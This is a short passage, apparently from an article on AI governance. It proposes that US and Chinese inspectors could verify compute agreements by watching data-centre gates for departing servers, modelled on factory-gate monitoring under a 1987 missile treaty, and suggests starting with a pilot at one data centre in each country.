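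Inspectors might not have to enter data centres at first. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of certain factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and X-ray some of them, without entering the factory. Inspectors at a data centre's gates could catch heavy servers leaving in the same way without seeing the models inside, but they would not learn what the chips were computing. The United States and China could begin with a cheap experiment at one data centre each.
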